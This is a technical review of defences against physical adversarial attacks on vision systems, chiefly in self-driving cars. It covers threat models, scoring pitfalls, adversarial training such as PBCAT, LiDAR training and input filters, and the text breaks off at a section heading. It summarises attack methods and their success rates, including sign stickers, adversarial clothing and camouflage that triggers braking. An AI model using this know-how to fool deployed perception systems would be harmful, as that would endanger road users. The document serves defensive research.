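# Defending vision systems against physical adversarial examples: training, architecture and cross-sensor checks

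## Physical attacks on vision systems and the three tiers of defence

A machine-vision system interprets sensor data, for example to identify a stop sign or a tumour. Deep neural networks now do most of this work, but they have a well-documented weakness. An attacker can make a network give a wrong answer by altering its input, sometimes so slightly that a person would not notice. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*.

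Researchers first made adversarial examples by editing image files. A *digital attack* like this changes the pixels after the camera has recorded them, so the attacker needs access to the data. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, showed that an attacker doesn't need that access. They printed altered pictures, photographed the pages with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled an image classifier. A *physical adversarial example* is a change made in the world, before the sensor records it, that causes a model to give a wrong output. Ordinary computer security offers little protection against it, because the attacker doesn't break into the system and the camera accurately records the altered object.

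### From a sticker to a missed stop

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a few black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their target network classified the stop sign as a different sign of their choosing in 84.8% of the video frames.

That network was a *classifier*, which only had to label a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a *detector*, which searches the whole frame, draws a box around each object and gives each box a class and a confidence score. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs of this kind did not fool two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A year later, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018)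 presented stickers that made YOLO v2 miss a stop sign in 63.5% of outdoor frames. YOLO v2 divides each frame into 361 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, so the stickers had to keep the stop-sign score low in all 1,805 boxes, wherever in the frame the sign appeared.

Even then, missing a sign in one frame does not necessarily make the car miss the stop. A *tracker* links the detector's results from frame to frame. It opens a record for an object only after several detections in a row, and deletes the record only after the object has gone undetected for several consecutive frames. Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving system, requires four detections to open a record and six missed frames to delete one. A *planner* uses the tracked objects to decide whether to stop, and a controller applies the brakes. The sticker therefore succeeds only if the tracker has no record of the sign when the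 car reaches the last point from which it can still stop in time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on sign detection would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs carrying three published attacks and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance, then fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The attacks looked strong frame by frame, with the best one scoring 71.2%, but the car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs for each combination. This was because the tracker had registered the sign well before the car had to brake. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 still found one of the attacked signs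 in 90.4% of frames.

The same team then rebuilt the attacks to concentrate on the distances that decide the outcome. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, and with YOLO v5 at 35 mph the car ran the sign in every run. The tracker was therefore much less effective against attacks that accounted for it than against those that didn't. The simulation may slightly overstate the tracker's effectiveness, because it dropped detections independently at the measured rate. Real misses probably come in clusters, and a cluster of misses causes the tracker to delete a record.

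### Kinds of attack and what they aim at

The path from the attacker's computer to the model's input has two steps that a digital attack skips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the image that finally reaches the model as

$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the pattern the attacker computed, $M$ the manufacturing step (printing, for instance), $R$ the recording of the result by a sensor, and $c$ the conditions at that moment. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the camera then views the print from changing distances and angles and in changing light. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values loses its effect somewhere along this path, so a physical attack has to keep working across the whole range of conditions it will meet.

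*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) rebuilt 87 real scenes as three-dimensional computer models and viewed fixed adversarial patches in them from many positions. Patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Results from one camera position are therefore weak evidence that a patch is dangerous on the road or that a defence against it works.

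Attacks come in four main kinds. A *patch attack* stays within one limited region of the image, such as a sticker, but may set the pixels there to any value. A *texture attack* covers most of an object's surface, as with printed clothing or camouflage on a car, so a filter that removes small, unusual regions may miss it. An attacker can also change an object's shape, for example by 3D-printing an obstacle that a laser scanner measures correctly but the model processing the scan misinterprets. *Spoofing* feeds a sensor false signals, such as laser pulses that create points where there is no object. Some attacks fall between these kinds, such as projecting a pattern of light onto a sign or placing a translucent film on the lens, which alters every picture the camera takes.

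Research on physical attacks focuses heavily on surface appearance, and research on defences does so even more. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of driving AI and found that 63.0% of the attacks altered the physical scene and 27.8% targeted a sensor with signals or light. Half of all the attacks worked through surface appearance. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) found that the physical defences it surveyed dealt mainly with patches. There is much less evidence on how to defend against projected light or odd shapes.

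What the attacker wants varies too:

- **Hide an object.** The detector reports no stop sign, or no pedestrian.
- **Create an object.** The detector reports a sign or an obstacle that does not exist.
- **Change its label.** The system sees the sign but reads it as a different one.
- **Shift its position.** The system sees the object and names it correctly but puts it in the wrong place.

Hiding and creating are not equally hard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial cars commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment while a creating attack needs to succeed only once. (In their tests on production cars, 28 of 30 combinations of hiding attack, sign and vehicle failed.)

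Shifting has had less attention, and is awkward for defenders because no object disappears. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a fixed vehicle camouflage whose appearance changes as another car drives past. The passing car's detector places the vehicle slightly further from its true position in each frame, the tracker registers this drift as motion, and the planner brakes for a vehicle that seems to be cutting in. In recorded street scenes with the camouflage rendered onto the vehicle by computer, the attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. This figure does not account for printing errors or real paint. The attack relies on the change of viewing angle, which is normally an obstacle for attackers, and on the tracker, which had protected the car from the stop-sign stickers.

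A physical attack on medical imaging alters the surface of the patient's body, for example with a mark on the skin beside a mole, or places an object in the field of view, for example on the body during an X-ray. Editing the stored scan is a digital attack, and the first defence against it is ordinary access control on hospital systems.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of incoming light, typically 20 to 60 times a second. A single camera does not measure depth, so software has to infer distance from motion or from a trained model (Viktor and Kiss, 2026, *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*). LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return. If the round trip takes a time $\tau$, the surface lies at a distance $d = c\tau/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Many such measurements make up a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional map of the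 surfaces around the car. The common type of LiDAR gives no velocity within a single frame (*Velocity Estimation from LiDAR Sensors Motion Distortion Effect*). Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance, direction and also velocity, which it gets from the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when the object reflecting it moves. It works well in rain and fog but has coarser spatial resolution than optical sensors (Viktor and Kiss, 2026, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*). These differences help a defender, because a printed sticker changes the colour that the camera measures but has almost no effect on the geometry or speed that LiDAR and radar measure. An object with an altered shape, however, can affect the camera and the LiDAR together.

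### Writing down the threat model

No defence works against every attacker, so calling a system "robust" means little without a *threat model*, which states the limits on the attack. A defender can draft one by filling in five entries.

- **Area.** How much of the image or of an object's surface can the attacker change? A guarantee against a small sticker does not extend to a printed coat.
- **Place.** Can the pattern sit only on the object under attack, or also beside it, on the road, on a billboard or on the lens?
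- **Number.** One patch or several? Some defences rest on there being only one, and they lose their guarantee when a second appears.
- **Sensors reached.** Camera only, or LiDAR and radar as well? In *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of driving systems that learn perception and planning jointly, the attacker reaches the cameras and leaves the other sensors alone. That is a reasonable assumption for stickers and a poor one for someone with a laser.
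- **Knowledge.** What does the attacker know about the model, and about the defence? With *white-box* knowledge the attacker has the model's full design and parameters. With *black-box* knowledge the attacker sees none of the internals and must work from outputs or from a similar model. *Grey-box* lies between the two.

Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed assumed white-box knowledge. Even for a commercial car whose software is secret, it is safer to assume that the attacker knows the defence and to treat secrecy as extra protection. A defence that depends on secrecy can fail if the software leaks or the attacker finds a close enough substitute.

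It also helps to state which attacks a threat model excludes. Yuan and Zhang's threat model covers fixed, flat, printed patches in mostly static scenes and explicitly excludes altered shapes and displays that change over time, so readers can tell which attacks their results do not address.

### How to read the scores

An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. The rebuilt stop-sign attacks, whose results are described above, were adaptive attacks on the tracker. Attacks that predate a defence are an easy test of it, but many defences have been tested against nothing harder. In the review by Shen and colleagues, only three of the eight papers proposing defences included any form of adaptive attack.

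*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. It deserves as much attention as accuracy under attack, because a loss of clean accuracy affects every trip and scan, and attacks are presumably rare.

Detectors are usually scored with *AP50*, which covers both boxes and labels. A predicted box counts as correct when it has the right class and overlaps the true box by at least 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number.

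AP50 can stay the same even when predicted boxes are shifted sideways. If a box of the right size shifts by a fraction $s$ of its width, its overlap with the true box is $(1-s)/(1+s)$, which stays at or above the required one half until $s$ passes one third. For a car seen from behind, that is an error of roughly 60 centimetres. A defender worried about false cut-ins should therefore measure displacement directly.

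*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. It is easy to misread because an "attempt" can be a video frame or a whole drive, and because detectors also fail without being attacked. The 71.2% from the stop-sign experiment shows both problems. It is an average of miss rates over nine distance bands, and beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 also missed the unaltered sign in every frame. Using the detection rates that Wang and colleagues published, the same calculation gives about 66% for a stop sign with no stickers, so most of the apparent success came from the detector's short range. An attack success rate needs to be reported with the failure rate on clean objects and, for a vehicle, the rate at which the car actually does the wrong thing.

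### Three tiers of defence

One review, by Wei and colleagues, groups defences by whether they act before, inside or after the model. Another, by Shen and colleagues, separates methods that harden the model from methods that check its output for consistency. For someone building a system, it is more practical to group defences by order of construction, which gives three tiers, each based on a different assumption about the attacker.

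The first tier is training, in which developers expose the model to simulated attacks and teach it to answer correctly anyway. This usually adds no hardware and no delay once the system is running. The defence relies on real attacks resembling the simulated ones in kind, size and position, and it can fail when they differ. For example, Wei and colleagues describe work in which training on patches at fixed positions was insufficient against attackers who chose the position.

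The second tier changes the model itself or adds modules in front of it. An *input filter* finds suspected attack regions and masks or repairs them before the main model processes the image. It relies on the assumption that attack regions look different from ordinary scenery, so an attacker who knows the filter can try to make a pattern that looks ordinary. Other designs limit how much any small region can influence the output. Some of these are *certified defences*, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change the output on a given input. The threat model typically sets a maximum size and number of patches, and the proof does not cover attacks that exceed these limits. *Sensor fusion*, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, also belongs in this tier when a single model does the combining. It helps only if the model does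 not depend too heavily on the sensor under attack.

The third tier is the *cross-sensor check*, in which the system interprets each sensor's data separately and compares the results while it runs. If the LiDAR registers a solid object the size of a van and the camera's detector reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The check needs no knowledge of what an attack looks like, but it assumes that the attacker cannot produce the same false scene in two sensors at once, and that both sensors can observe the fact in dispute. The second assumption is shaky for a stop sign, because LiDAR can confirm that a flat plate stands by the road, but its geometry holds little information about what is printed on it. The system also cannot tell from a disagreement alone which sensor is right, so the designers have to decide in advance whether the car should slow down, trust one of the sensors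 or hand control to a person.

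## Training the model on simulated physical attacks

*Data augmentation* is the training defence that takes the least computation. Developers alter the training images at random and keep the correct labels, so the model learns to ignore the alterations. *Photometric* augmentation changes brightness, contrast or colour, and *geometric* augmentation shifts, crops or rotates the image. *Random occlusion* covers part of the image with a blank or noisy rectangle, which teaches the model to recognise an object from the parts that remain visible. None of these methods needs a simulated attacker, and they add very little to training time.

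Training on images with random changes of brightness and position, or with parts covered, prepares a model for shade, poor framing and dirt, but offers little protection against a pattern designed to fool it. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a small traffic-sign classifier with random changes of brightness and position. It read 97.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 76.1% when an adversarial patch covered 2.4% of the image. When they trained the same network on heavily occluded signs, its accuracy under attack fell to 70.0%. For a larger network, training on occluded signs raised accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 80.7%.

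In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained two classifiers of German traffic signs. They trained the first on signs with patches of random pixels pasted at random places, and the second on signs with patches designed by a simulated attacker. They then tested both against a stronger attack, in which the attacker chose both the pattern and the position of the patch. The first classifier failed on 79.9% of the test signs, and the second on about 10%.

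Training with random occlusion prepares a model for average patches, but an attacker searches for the most damaging one. The patch in this experiment measured 8 by 8 pixels with three colour channels, so the attacker could set 192 values. Random sampling almost never produces the rare combinations that push a classifier towards a particular wrong answer. A model trained only on random patches learns to cope with missing information, but an adversarial patch adds false information, and the attacker can place it where the model is most easily misled.

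Random occlusion is more useful as preparation for another defence. Some certified defences mask parts of the image and compare the classifier's predictions, which works only if the classifier can still read a masked sign. Saxena and colleagues found that a single mask could hide the digits on a speed limit sign, and that a normally trained ResNet-50 (a common image network) had a certified accuracy of 4.8%. Training on images covered with random pairs of the defence's masks raised this to 60.0%, but accuracy on unattacked images with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

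### The min-max objective

Adversarial training replaces the random alterations with the most harmful ones that a simulated attacker can find. For attacks confined to a region, developers look for model parameters that satisfy

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\odot m\|_\infty \le \beta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta\odot m),\,y\big)\right]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

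- $x$ is a training image and $y$ the correct answer, which for a detector means the true boxes and their classes.
- $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the pixels. The mask $m$ is a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, so the change survives only where the mask is one.
- $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The *loss* $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$.
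- The *max* is the attacker's part: find the change that makes the loss as large as possible. The condition under it says that no pixel may change by more than $\beta$. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta = 1$ allows any pixel value, as a patch attack does.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the training images, and the *min* is the developer's part: adjust $\theta$ until that average is as small as possible.

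If the mask is one everywhere and $\beta$ is tiny, for example 4/255, the attacker can change every pixel, but only by an amount nobody would notice. Training against this attacker is called *$l_\infty$ adversarial training*, the standard defence against digital attacks. Random occlusion drops the max and draws $\delta$ and $m$ at random.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. In practice, the simulated attacker computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. It then moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats the process. Each repetition needs another pass through the network, so adversarial training takes a lot of computation. The measured protection also depends on how long the attacker searches. On small photographs of everyday objects, one of the models that Rao and colleagues trained on adversarial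 patches failed on 16.4% of images against a short search and on 57.2% when the search ran a hundred times longer. Testing only against a short search can therefore make a mediocre defence look good.

### Where to put the patch: work on classifiers

Much of the early research concerned how to choose the mask, which the formula does not specify. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, first tested whether $l_\infty$ training already protects against physical attacks. Against strong attacks with stickers on stop signs, the best $l_\infty$-trained model was right less than half the time. Similar models were much more accurate against the faint noise they had trained on, so the training had worked, but for a different threat model.

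Wu and colleagues then trained on small adversarial rectangles. To limit computation, they slid a plain grey rectangle over the image, noted where it raised the loss most, and then searched for the worst pattern at that spot. The resulting classifier correctly classified over 90% of the attacked stop signs. Training on rectangles also helped against adversarial eyeglass frames on faces, so the simulated shape need not match the real one closely. The stop-sign test was small, with 40 signs, and the team added the stickers digitally.

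Rao and colleagues optimized the patch's pattern and position together, moving the patch slightly whenever that raised the loss. Their results on German traffic signs show the effects of position and pattern separately. The figures are the percentage of test signs on which each classifier failed.

| Training | No attack | Patch in one fixed place | Patch in an optimised place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7 | 12.5 | 98.8 |
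| Random pixels, random place | 2.0 | 6.7 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial, one fixed place | 2.1 | 3.0 | 93.9 |
| Adversarial, random place | 2.1 | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial, optimised place | 2.4 | 3.1 | 10.4 |

The classifier trained with patches in a fixed position performs very well when the patch stays there, but when the patch moves, it does worse than the classifier trained only with patches of random pixels. Varying the patch's position during training accounted for most of the improvement. Optimising the position improved results by a further six percentage points on signs. On everyday photographs, however, random placement did better with the same computing budget, failing 35.7% of the time compared with 62.8% for optimised placement. It is not obvious in advance which method will suit a new task.

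In these sign tests, Rao and colleagues kept every patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels of a 32 by 32 image, because covering the centre can destroy the information that identifies the sign. Saxena and colleagues found that a single blank mask over the centre raised the error of their small, normally trained classifier to between 50% and 59%. The figure of about 10% therefore does not cover stickers placed directly over the symbol, which are an easy attack.

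A printed sticker also differs from these patches because its maker cannot redesign it for every frame. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) trained against *universal* patches, single patterns that work across many images. Finding one from scratch at every training step would take far too long, so they kept a collection of patches throughout training. At each step they took a stored patch, briefly improved it against the current model, trained the model on the result, and moved the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one.

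They tried this on a traffic-light detector, one of the few adversarial-training results on a road task beyond classification. A patch covering 0.45% of the frame cut the ordinary detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over the classes) from 0.41 to 0.09. After training, the detector scored 0.35 to 0.38 under attack, depending on how they initialised the patches, and still scored 0.41 on clean images. Without the defence, the attack reduced recall only from 0.47 to 0.37, which suggests that most of the drop in mean average precision came from detections of traffic lights that did not exist.

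Metzen and colleagues also retested an older method that trains a model against a single evolving patch. On a standard image-classification task, the trained model kept 41% accuracy when the attacker's search started from random noise, but 9% when the search started from a piece of a real photograph, because the model had adapted to one style of attack.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

A street scene can contain dozens of people and vehicles, and an attacker may put a pattern on any of them. If developers search for the worst patch on each object separately, each training step takes more computation as the number of objects grows. Patterns on clothing add a second problem because they may cover most of a person. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *PBCAT* (patch-based composite adversarial training).

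1. **Place a patch.** Each labelled object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, at a random position inside its bounding box. If the patch always sat in the same place relative to the box, the detector could learn to find the box from the patch.
2. **Divide it.** The method cuts the square into an 8 by 8 grid of 64 sub-patches.
3. **Keep the sensitive half.** It averages the size of the gradient within each sub-patch and keeps the 32 with the highest values, since changes there are likely to affect the loss most. These 32 small squares form the mask $m$.
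4. **Add faint noise everywhere.** A second perturbation covers the whole image and changes no pixel by more than 4/255. The total change is $\delta_p \odot m + \delta_g$, where $\delta_p$ is the patch and $\delta_g$ the faint noise.
5. **Use each gradient twice.** One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for the model's parameters and also the gradient for the pixels. PBCAT uses the first to improve the model and the second to strengthen the attack. It repeats each batch of images eight times in a row, carrying the attack forward, and goes through the dataset an eighth as often, so the total number of passes stays close to that of ordinary training.

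The simulated patches are milder than real ones. In the main experiments, PBCAT changes each patch pixel by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range, while a real sticker can use any printable colour. Any protection against unrestricted patches therefore depends on the model generalising beyond the patches it was trained on.

### Scores under adaptive attack

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 118,287 general photographs covering 80 kinds of object, then tested how well it found people under three adaptive attacks that hide a person. AdvPatch is a square patch on the body, AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that covers the clothes, and AdvCaT is clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage. They tested AdvPatch on the Inria set of pedestrian photographs, and the other two by rendering a three-dimensional figure into photographs of real places. The table gives AP50.

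| Defence | Type | Clean, Inria | AdvPatch | Clean, rendered | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | Input filter | 95.9 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Input filter | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EPGF | Input filter | 95.1 | 43.2 | 86.7 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | Input filter | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| PatchZero | Input filter | 96.2 | 38.5 | 79.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
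| NAPGuard | Input filter | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| AD-YOLO | Patch detection | 90.0 | 39.0 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| FNC | Filter inside the model | 96.8 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| APE | Filter inside the model | 96.2 | 47.9 | 81.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| UDF | Trained frame around the image | 69.1 | 19.3 | 84.9 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| MTD | $l_\infty$ training | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | $l_\infty$ training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
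| PBCAT | Patches and faint noise | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Several filters helped against the square patch, and Jedi helped most. Against clothing, no defence without adversarial training scored above 6.0. AdvOD, which uses adversarial training, scored much higher, although its developers had designed it for faint digital noise. PBCAT roughly doubled AdvOD's score on AdvTexture.

PBCAT still loses much of its accuracy under attack. On the rendered scenes, its AP50 fell from 92.5 without an attack to 60.2 under AdvTexture, a loss of about a third. Most of the evidence is also limited to detecting people. When Li and colleagues attacked all 80 kinds of object with small patches, PBCAT scored 37.8, against 30.7 for AdvOD and 18.4 for the undefended detector.

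### Why patches alone were not enough

Li and colleagues removed parts of PBCAT to see what each contributed. The comparison below sets their results beside those of AdvOD, which trains only on faint noise.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
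| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected sub-patches and faint noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(For PBCAT under AdvTexture, the ablation table in the paper has 63.3 where the main table has 60.2.)

Training on square patches alone did not help the detector, even against a square patch. This is surprising because patch training worked for classifiers, and it shows that a method that works for one may not work for the other. Adding square patches to training on faint noise helped against AdvPatch but seems to have made the detector more vulnerable to adversarial clothing. Selecting sensitive sub-patches made the combination work against all three attacks, whereas using a random half of the sub-patches gave only 14.2 on AdvTexture.

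Training on larger patches can weaken a model's defense, even against attacks that cover a large area. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch's side length in a version with 16 sub-patches, AP50 fell from 78.3 to 63.4 under AdvPatch and from 50.8 to 24.6 under AdvTexture. They suspect that a large, strong patch hides the object and leaves the model little to learn from, and that the model's limited capacity adds to the problem. Faint noise may help against adversarial clothing because it covers the whole image without hiding anything.

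PBCAT's results depend heavily on its settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% cut the AdvTexture score from 60.2 to 19.0, and keeping 30% cut it to 43.7. Selecting single pixels instead of small squares gave 20.4 on AdvTexture but 59.4 on AdvCaT, the latter slightly better than the standard version. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same three attacks they used for their main results, so a new attack could well produce lower scores. A team that adopts PBCAT will probably need to tune it again, and would benefit from leaving at least one attack out of the tuning for the final test.

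### Other detectors and the cost of training

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on FCOS, which predicts boxes in a single stage, and on DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, AdvOD | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
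| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, AdvOD | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT had the best score in every column for both detectors, but FCOS remained vulnerable to camouflage and DN-DETR to the repeating texture. On FCOS, faint-noise training made AdvPatch more effective than it had been with no defence, and PBCAT gained only four points over ordinary training. A result on Faster R-CNN is therefore a poor guide to how another detector will behave, so each detector needs its own test.

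The table does not include the YOLO family, which was the target in several of the stop-sign experiments. PBCAT starts from a *backbone* (the part of a detector that extracts features from the image) already adversarially trained on a very large dataset. Such backbones are available for ResNet-50 but not for YOLO's custom networks. Starting from one seems to matter. When Li and colleagues reproduced MTD without such a backbone, it scored 1.4 on AdvTexture, compared with 30.5 for AdvOD, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

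In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, which combines adversarial training with a spectral filter, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied $l_\infty$ training to YOLOv8. They found a severe trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy with the original backbone, so they replaced that backbone with ResNet-50. The detector still scored only 66.25 on clean Inria images, compared with 95.96 for Faster R-CNN with the same kind of training.

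Where a suitable backbone exists, the extra computing is modest. On eight Nvidia 3090 graphics cards, PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN, 38 for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR, compared with 34, 26 and 32 hours for AdvOD. Most of the difference came from selecting the patch locations, which the code did on the CPU.

### What happens to clean accuracy

Adversarial training on faint noise can make models less accurate on ordinary images. In the face-recognition test by Wu and colleagues, the $l_\infty$ models that best resisted the eyeglass attack had a clean accuracy below 70%, compared with 98.9% for the original model. Training on patches lowers clean accuracy much less. The rectangle-trained sign classifier from Wu and colleagues correctly classified about 95% of clean signs, down from 98.7%, and the sign classifiers in the table from Rao and colleagues lost no clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues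 suggest that an image with an obvious patch is so unlike a clean one that learning to classify patched images hardly affects accuracy on clean ones. They also left half of each training batch clean.

PBCAT combines patches with faint noise, and its clean score on Inria fell only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. On the rendered scenes the clean score rose from 86.4 to 92.5. These averages can hide poorer detection of distant people. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* that a detector with $l_\infty$ training coped worse with adversarial clothes as the wearer moved away from the camera, which they attributed to its reduced ability to detect small objects. A car has to detect a pedestrian while there is still room to brake, so a developer should compare clean accuracy before and after training separately for each range of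 distances.

### Unseen attacks and printed clothes

PBCAT never trains on clothing, so its scores on AdvTexture and AdvCaT are evidence that its protection transfers to a new kind of attack. Li and colleagues also tested two published patch attacks designed against the ordinary Faster R-CNN. PBCAT raised AP50 from 31.7 to 90.9 on one and from 54.4 to 86.3 on the other. When they designed patches against one PBCAT detector and used them on another, scores ranged from 59.9 to 83.1, compared with 56.3 to 77.6 on the detectors the patches were designed for. Attacks are therefore less effective when the attacker doesn't know the defence, though the difference was slight for some pairs of detectors.

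Li and colleagues tested a PBCAT-trained detector on four existing videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, indoors and outdoors. It found the wearers in most frames, while an undefended detector often missed them. However, the clothes had been designed to fool undefended detectors, so the attacks were not adaptive.

In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, plain $l_\infty$ training scored an AP50 of 99.01 and 100.00 on recordings of the same two kinds of clothing. Under adaptive digital attacks, the same defence scored 29.08 and 39.59, and 9.59 against a large patch on a T-shirt. Because such a weak defence scores almost perfectly on the recordings, results on them can't establish that PBCAT is any better.

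The 2025 clothing experiment tested the harder case, in which the attacker designs a pattern against a particular defence. Its team printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed people turning around in them. Clothes designed against the undefended Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from the $l_\infty$-trained version in 5.47% of frames, while clothes designed against the trained version did so in 76.56%. A single outfit designed against three models, one undefended and two defended, hid the wearer from the trained detector in 64.84% of frames and from the undefended one in 96.09%, so the attacker doesn't have to know exactly which of several defences is running.

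Li and colleagues did not print clothes designed to defeat PBCAT. They argue that adaptive digital tests are sufficient because printing errors and changes in lighting usually weaken an attack. This is a fair reason to treat the digital scores as conservative, but it doesn't guarantee that they are. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the input filter Jedi scored best of nine defences against the digital version of the combined outfit but only fifth against the printed version, a drop they attribute to unrealistic rendering. PBCAT's digital results are strong evidence that it improves on earlier training methods, but its success rate against printed clothing designed to defeat it has not been measured.

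### The same idea on LiDAR

LiDAR measures shape rather than colour, so a simulated attack on a LiDAR detector has to be an object. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed an object that hid a whole car from a detector 80% of the time when placed on the car's roof. They simulated this by calculating which laser pulses would hit the object and adding the resulting points to recorded scans. A random object on the roof reduced accuracy only slightly, so here too the worst case is much worse than the average one.

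Tu and colleagues tried two training defences. The first puts a randomly generated object on the roof of a random vehicle in every training scan, which is the LiDAR counterpart of random occlusion. The second is adversarial training. Designing a full attack for every training step would take too much computation, so the method adjusts the object's shape only once per model update and periodically restarts from a new random shape. They reported that such training significantly reduced missed detections, and described the work as a pilot study.

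Random shapes may be more useful here than random patches are for cameras. Cars with roof cargo are rare in the training data, so the detector may fail partly because they are unfamiliar, which training on random shapes can correct. This training also prepares the detector for ordinary cargo such as canoes and furniture.

LiDAR results from different teams are hard to compare. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that attacks with physical objects are hard to reproduce because experimental set-ups and hardware vary. They released a common test framework and used it to transfer simulated attacks to a real LiDAR. Until defences have gone through a shared test like this, a developer should measure the benefit of LiDAR training on the sensor and detector that the vehicle will use.

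## Finding and removing patches before the model sees them

An input filter repairs the image before it reaches the detector. Unlike adversarial training, it leaves the detector unchanged, so it suits a team that has bought its detector or lacks the resources to retrain it. Most filters work in four steps.

1. **Score.** The filter gives each pixel or region a number for how suspicious it is.
2. **Mask.** It marks the regions that score above a threshold, and often tidies the result, for example by completing a ragged outline.
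3. **Fill.** It replaces the marked pixels with black, grey, a blur or a guess at the background.
4. **Detect.** The ordinary detector runs on the repaired image.

Filters differ mainly in how they score regions of the image. What they fill the removed region with seems to matter less, though the evidence conflicts. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared black, grey and reconstructed fills across nine filters and found little difference overall. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with its own filter. On one patch, mean average precision was 79.3 with a black fill and 92.6 with a generated background.

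### What gives a patch away

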